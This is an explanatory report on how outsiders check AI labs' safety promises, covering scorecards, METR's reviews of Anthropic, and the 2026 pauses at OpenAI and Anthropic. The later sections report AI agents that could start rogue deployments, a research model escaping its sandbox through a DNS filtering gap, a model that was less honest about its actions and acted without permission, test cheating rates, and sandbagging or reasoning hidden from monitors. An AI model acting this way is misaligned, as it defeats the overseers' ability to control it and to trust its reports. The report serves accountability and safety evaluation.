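The gap is widest in governance, where labs could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who are independent of the teams they review check whether the company follows its own rules. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75% on that criterion, and only three other companies (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned a similar role.

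Even the best practice on setting thresholds is weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Many frameworks also commit the company only to "consider" a pause or to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a lab's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

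They also warn that a company may not do what its framework says. For example, someone grading the text of xAI's framework would want to reward its numerical limit on dishonesty, even though xAI soon released a model that was well over the limit.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators. FLI averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

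| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D- | D |
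| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | D- |

The other two domains are current harms, where Anthropic's B- was the best grade, and existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. Existential safety means being prepared for AI that matches or exceeds people, and the reviewers found no credible plan at any company for controlling such AI.

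The written comments are more useful than the grades for checking promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, a B-, because the reviewers also credited its detailed thresholds, threat modelling and provisions for accountability. Someone who saw only that grade would not learn that the company had removed its general pause clause four months earlier.

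The survey also drew out a detail the public rarely learns, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". For anyone checking internal deployment, that admission is more useful than OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment. OpenAI's candour gave critics something specific to object to, while every other company avoided explaining how its outside tests related to internal use.

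The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's pause in August and the promises of access in September. On December 2, FLI's home page still listed the July edition and no later one.

### Whether companies are becoming more secretive

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies only on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. For the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from the data and computing power behind a model to its effects after release. They asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that didn't, they compiled the information themselves, with some help from AI agents whose findings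 they checked by hand.

The mean score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

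The mean had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The large drop in 2025 may partly reflect stricter scoring rather than greater secrecy. That year's edition was the first to change the indicators, and the researchers deliberately made some of them harder to satisfy, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points.

Details that don't depend on the scoring are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped participating. Training compute was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least, which makes it hard to check a limit on compute from published figures.

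### What a zero means

A company can score zero because it took no action or because it didn't disclose what it did. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has difficulty telling bad practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. In the White House study, only the commitment to public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have fulfilled the other seven commitments without disclosing it and scored zero on nearly all of them.

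For this reason the figure for weight security is better read as a range. Excluding Palantir, which the researchers say doesn't build frontier models, 15 companies were scored on three indicators each, and their documents supported eight of the 45. If those documents were accurate, the companies were doing between 18% and 100% of what they had promised. The study established the lower figure, and headlines about such numbers tend to report it as the actual rate.

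There is still a good case for counting silence as failure. If evaluators gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, the least open company would gain the most. Wang and colleagues also note that at least one company satisfied each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

When a company has promised to publish something, the lack of a publication is enough to show that it broke the promise, however well it behaves in private. In May 2024, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) signed the Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published one by June 2026.

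Mistral objected to its F in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that the index penalises companies like itself that release their weights, since the businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the few companies that decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point that a grader looking only at the developer would miss safeguards that belong in the finished product. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a framework or a whistleblower policy, so Mistral's openness explains only part of the grade.

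Chinese companies are harder to score because China relies more on binding rules and official standards than on voluntary pledges, so its companies have less reason to publish the kind of document that earns points. FLI gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to correct for this. The reviewers still gave DeepSeek an F, and FLI attributes the few marks Chinese companies got for their frameworks largely to the regulations they operate under.

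### How weights and reviewers change the ranking

OpenAI beat Anthropic 25 to 24 in the White House study. Part of OpenAI's total came from the commitment to help with society's greatest challenges, where it earned points for a partnership to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment and for free AI courses for teachers. Anthropic earned no points on that commitment. On the five commitments most closely related to safety (red-teaming, sharing information, weight security, outside reports of flaws and public reporting), Anthropic satisfied 18 of 19 indicators and OpenAI 16. Both rankings are correct, but only the second is very useful to someone concerned mainly with dangerous models.

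The way scores are weighted can change the companies' ranking, even with the same evidence and questions. Google finished ahead of Microsoft, 77% to 73%, when every indicator counted equally. If every commitment counts equally instead, Microsoft leads 74% to 72% because it did well on commitments with few indicators.

Questions that don't apply to a company cause similar trouble. Anthropic made no models that generate audio or images, so it automatically received all four points for watermarking. The study's main text lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security, but the detailed scores give it full marks by default. The mean score for weight security is 17% if Palantir gets zero and 23% if it gets full marks, and both figures appear in the paper. Palantir's overall score is 47% in the detailed scores, but without its seven automatic points, it satisfied 7 of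 the remaining 23 indicators, or 30%.

FLI's grades depend more on who is judging. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which is 0.02 below the boundary, and FLI still calls it a C+ in one place in its text. If four experts graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain score would have been 0.25 higher and the overall score about 0.04 higher, enough to keep the C+. FLI doesn't publish the individual grades, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. It has also added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous edition, including one on military work, so some of the movement in grades may come from those changes.

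The panel's outlook also matters. Axios notes that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers are respected researchers, and being concerned about a danger doesn't disqualify them from judging precautions against it. But one indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that rejected the ban for considered reasons would do worse on that indicator, even if it tested its models carefully.

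Scorecards share people and methods, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, and FLI took its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI. The scorecards' standards still differ a great deal. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34%, and a few months later FLI's panel gave a newer version a B-. The change of version probably matters less than the fact that SaferAI measured the text against mature industries, while the panel used its own judgement of what a letter grade should mean.

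### Writing to the rubric

Once companies know the questions, they can prepare answers, which can usefully lead them to disclose more. In 2024, companies taking part in the transparency index published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some revealed how much compute they had used. But Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers wrote, so a high score partly reflects how much work a company put into the index.

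Whether that work helps the public depends on what a company must do to satisfy the indicator. An indicator on training compute requires it to disclose a number that somebody may later be able to prove false, while an indicator on whether it has a policy only requires it to write one. On its website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists ways for each company to raise its future score "with relatively modest effort", and for several companies these include publishing a policy for whistleblowers. Such a policy is worth having, but it requires little of the company until somebody uses it. FLI accounts for this by grading a company's record separately from its policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it.

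FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them had answered it. Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and the evidence on participation is mixed, since xAI declined the survey in the same edition for the first time. None of the four projects has shown that its scores made a company safer, and any such effect would be very hard to separate from those of new laws and competition.

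Evaluators can avoid relying on flattering company documents by testing the models directly. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs models through 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Yet two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read, so a single grade for Google would have hidden both results. A company can't improve these numbers by writing a better policy, although it could train its models on similar tests. The larger limitation is that outside testers can run only the models a lab has released, unless the lab cooperates.

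## Outside evaluators with access to internal data

When a lab cooperates, an outside evaluator can test a model before its public release, read the records behind a published claim and question the people who wrote them. How much the evaluator can confirm depends on how much access the lab gives.

### Six levels of access

The levels usually build on one another, though a lab can skip one.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Promises it can test | What stays hidden |
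|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Rerun published tests and attack the safeguards | Blocking dangerous requests, reporting accurate scores | Every model the lab hasn't released |
| Unreleased model | Run tests before release or during internal use | Testing before release, staying below a capability threshold | How the lab trained the model, and whether it has a stronger one |
| Reasoning traces | Read the steps the model writes before it answers | Drawing out the model's full ability, keeping its reasoning open to monitoring | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
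| Internal documents | Compare private records with public statements | Honest risk reports, fair redactions, safeguards ready on time | Records the lab withholds, and anything nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | Ask how the work was really done | Following written procedures | What the staff don't know or won't say |
| Continuing access | Watch decisions and incidents as they happen | Pacing, limits on internal use, prompt reporting of incidents | Whatever the lab keeps outside the evaluator's role |

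Testing before release is the most familiar arrangement. METR, the nonprofit that does much of this work, lists pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These evaluations confirm that an outside group tested the model before the public got it, but not that it did so before the lab's own staff got it. OpenAI has admitted that its outside tests finished after its staff had access.

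Reasoning traces sometimes show whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. The traces are less reliable if the lab rewarded or penalized the model for what they contained. A model that is penalized whenever it writes down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. An evaluator can't find out what the lab rewarded in training by testing the finished model, so it has to ask the lab.

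METR uses an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that it asks the lab to confirm or deny in writing. One is that the lab has not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to its thresholds. Another is that METR can get the model to perform roughly as well as the lab's own staff can. METR also asks the lab to show its answers to employees, so that anyone who knows that an answer is wrong can object.

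### Reviewing a lab's own argument

The checklist exposed a mistake in the work that led to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its case relied on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

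METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by a separate team inside Anthropic, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It worked on the review from August 20 until late October, asking questions and rereading drafts as Anthropic revised them. On the checklist, Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic had lied, but its first answer was wrong, and a reader of the first draft could not have noticed the error.

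METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one employee, who had not seen the official answers. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is good because employees who haven't read the company's answers can't simply repeat them.

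METR agreed that the risk was very low but recorded three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version of its review. Its main worry was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by "instinct", without any written reasoning, in which case the traces and tests would not necessarily reveal them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities, but that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

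The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains models, how its models differ and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged the cuts reasonable. The only redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned the differences between models, including how much more "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) Anthropic had used for Opus 4. METR saw that estimate but had to rely on it without verifying it directly.

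The next year METR was less satisfied. It examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report where the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey with details of the follow-up. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

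In May 2026 METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on the survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

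METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic promises to publish its evidence as well as its conclusion, and although this conclusion was probably right, the evidence in the report was poor. Readers told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this main criticism.

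METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of the text as METR first received it and one of the revisions that Anthropic planned. METR (2026) had done the same in March with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Readers can therefore see what the company changed after criticism. But the reviews arrive late. The two on the August report appeared on October 20 and November 5, by which time Anthropic had newer models.

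### Four companies at once

Reviews like these start from whatever the lab chose to argue. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) instead set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a public account of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first attempt, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the raw reasoning traces. Each also shared nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

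METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). METR ran its own tests and also used results from an employee who had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, which a reviewer who only read documents would probably have missed.

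METR concluded that, between mid-February and mid-March, the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' defences. It expected that to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, though during a cybersecurity test rather than everyday internal use.

One improvement over the earlier terms was that the companies had no right to approve the report itself, although they could decide which of their nonpublic facts METR published. METR sent them a draft a week ahead and made only minor edits and additions in response.

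But any company could also leave without the public knowing, until it approved information for release. The report covers four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and dropped out. A company with bad results would have the most reason to leave, so the published results may be somewhat better than the full set would have been.

METR openly describes its other compromises. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it objected to one only if it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore provides useful evidence about the industry but little about whether any one lab kept a particular promise.

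### How much Anthropic has sped up

Six months after complaining that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation, METR published an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on November 5. METR's staff had worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

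thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes scores for unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, the compute used in each area, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a small number of cases Anthropic refused to provide information.

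METR's central finding is that Anthropic's best score on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. At this pace, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Since even the low end is well above 1, the scores show a clear acceleration, but its size is uncertain. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the index is only a proxy for the abilities that matter.

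METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR adds newer internal models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. This is a strong argument for access to internal models, since a lab's public releases can lag behind a change in its pace.

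METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls the number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little entirely on its own. In informal polls on Slack, staff using the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

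The 1.9 could be too high or too low. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. If a normal pace had been 25% faster than the one Anthropic recorded, for instance, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check. The figure could instead be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to have biased them towards finding one.

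### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

A doubling can put Anthropic over the automated research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy if automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and further acceleration is likely. Ajeya Cotra of METR, reading her colleagues' study, wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

Much of the study supports her. METR's best guess is a doubling, caused mostly by AI. It also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that, because it changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. The threshold covers expected doublings as well as observed ones, so Anthropic could have crossed it without yet reaching twice the old rate.

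The case against her reading depends on the baseline. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy uses two other baselines. One is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which may be higher than the average for METR's period. The other is the rate Anthropic "would otherwise expect". If that means the rate without AI's help, METR's figures fall short of a doubling. At 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the extra 0.9 (about 0.7) would come from AI and the remaining 0.2 from other causes. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled it. That figure is near the top of METR's range.

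Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable but not certain. By METR's numbers, Anthropic has crossed the threshold or come close to it, and the company was slow to make this clear. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR read the public and private versions of that report along with other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

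Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy. Crossing the threshold would also make outside review compulsory under the policy.

### Conclusions without the evidence

The public can read only part of METR's study. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

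Outsiders cannot currently check the reasoning. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Another expert with the same data might reach a different conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers must take some of the findings on trust more than others. Outsiders can recompute the trend in the index for public models and public benchmarks, and if Anthropic releases its newer models, they can test whether those score as well as METR's estimate implies. They can't run a similar check on the 80% share, which depends on how the company works from day to day. The finding that nothing is about to slow Anthropic down is even harder to check because, according to thezvi, the company redacted METR's analysis of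 the bottlenecks.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

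The second reason is serious. If Anthropic has found an unusually effective way to use AI in research, publishing it would help every lab speed up. This is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public and competitors, but Anthropic could still give a second evaluator the same material in confidence and ask whether it reaches the same conclusions. Congress could also subpoena the full report, as thezvi suggests. Either would reduce the public's dependence on METR without giving rivals anything useful.

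### The promise of permanent evaluators

While METR was working on this study, Anthropic promised a longer-lasting arrangement. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the terms that Amodei announced on September 12. Independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and publish their findings without editorial control by Anthropic. The commitment took effect immediately and did not depend on what other labs did.

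Permanent access could let evaluators detect changes that even a very deep review would miss because they happen after it ends. METR, for example, spent 11 weeks on its study. An evaluator who stays can record the day staff begin using a new model, and can notice if somebody turns off a monitor or if managers learn of an incident and don't report it.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He also included them in his proposals for legislation, and noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommended similar steps across the industry. McCandlish says the November study started earlier and is separate, so it does not count as a result of this promise.

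Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. The closest match on METR's list of its work is a project from October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the test and its publication, but three weeks with one system is much less than continuing access to a company.

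In the November study, METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic could remove most of the evidence for them. A lab could interpret a promise of publication "without editorial control" in the same way, leaving the evaluators' verdict alone but deleting the facts behind it as confidential. Someone checking the promise should therefore ask who decides what counts as confidential, and whether the evaluators may say publicly that they disagree with a redaction. They should also ask which systems and meetings the evaluators can see, and whether the evaluators must tell the public if the lab refuses a request.

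Labs have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an evaluator with employee-like access holds secrets worth stealing. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A lab could reasonably insist on strict security or keep its most sensitive records on its own premises, and an evaluator could still see those records under either condition.

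### How independent the evaluators are

METR doesn't depend on the labs for money. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. However, the labs give it free access to models and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

Outside evaluators depend on the labs for permission. Anthropic invited METR to conduct the November study. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. An evaluator that annoys a lab may not be invited again, and the lab can look for another or do without. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of its four-company report and smaller decisions along the way.

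The team that became METR also advised Anthropic on its first scaling policy, and Amodei's September essay singled METR out as a suitable evaluator. These ties are a reason to look closely at METR's record, which is fairly reassuring. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that an official risk report had understated the pace of progress. The May review is probably the better sign of independence, because Anthropic had nothing to gain from a finding that its survey was badly designed, whereas news of rapid progress may not have hurt it with investors just before it sold shares to the public.

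A permanent evaluator's staff may come to share a lab's assumptions after working beside its employees for years, or hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like. Rotating the individuals regularly would help, as would having a second organisation examine the same material.

Some of the other weaknesses would be easy to fix. A lab could agree in advance that any evaluator who leaves or is asked to leave will announce it and give a reason. It could let the Trust choose the evaluators and set the length of their contracts, and let the evaluators publish a list of every request the lab refused. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to evaluators and to the public. A law of the kind Amodei proposes could go further and require labs to admit evaluators, so that a lab could no longer end the scrutiny by withdrawing its invitation.

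## Checking a claimed pause or delay

An evaluator working inside a lab could see a training run stop and record the day it started again. But outsiders have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of the pauses and delays they announced in the second half of 2026. The claims also cover very different things. OpenAI interrupted some RL training in the summer, halted a wider range of work in September and then decided not to release a finished model, while Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining.

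### OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes several stoppages. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, its largest planned RL run and many workloads involving Astra were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune.

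OpenAI attributed the delay to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It wanted time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It said it would gather more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, but set no date or measurable standard.

OpenAI didn't give the start and end dates of its two-week RL pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* suggests that it began on July 20, when OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. If so, the pause ended around August 3, four days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The pause would have been a response to the break-in, and only the later restrictions on Astra would be evidence that the Critical threshold had an effect. Without the dates, a checker can't tell which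 promise the pause was meant to keep.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the pause while it lasted, because OpenAI announced it afterwards. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI that summer, but they were investigating how the agents had behaved, mostly between July 7 and 13 (Redwood Research, 2026). The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, according to the copy of the same text on beSpacific (2026).

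### The halt from September 20 to October 1

On September 20 an OpenAI research model that should have been offline got a message to a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This pause went further than the summer one because it also covered much of the everyday running of those models, but it did not cover less capable models.

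OpenAI paused the training run because its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the model had just done so. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming. It abandoned the model and planned a new run with better alignment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

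OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this 22 days later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the halt, teams of its agents had tried to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult route.

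One of the flaws is documented outside OpenAI. It was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers published a record of the flaw and new versions of the software after OpenAI reported it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The record is decent evidence that OpenAI did some serious testing, but it isn't evidence about whether training had stopped.

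The length and scope of the halt remain unclear. OpenAI counts 11 days from September 20, the day of the incident, but it decided on the wider halt "subsequently", so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days. It also announced a halt to "all" training of its most capable models, but named only RL training and internal inference as having resumed. It may not have been pretraining a model of that class at the time, or it may have continued pretraining during the halt.

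The incident also tested OpenAI's August rule to pause an activity unless staff can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours while staff were confused about whether to stop it. If the rule covered this alert, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this information, which is how outsiders know about it.

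### The model OpenAI decided not to release

Within days of announcing the September halt, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model that had escaped. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

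OpenAI stopped only the release of this version. It hoped to train the same base model with more RL and build later GPT-6 models from it. OpenAI set no condition for resuming the release because it had dropped this version rather than delayed it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old at the time, and customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Anthropic's delay until January

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its model weights and more progress on alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

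Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists what Anthropic says it is doing with the extra time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from its pretraining, RL and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

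Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued. As an experiment, after training a model that advances its capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more powerful successors.

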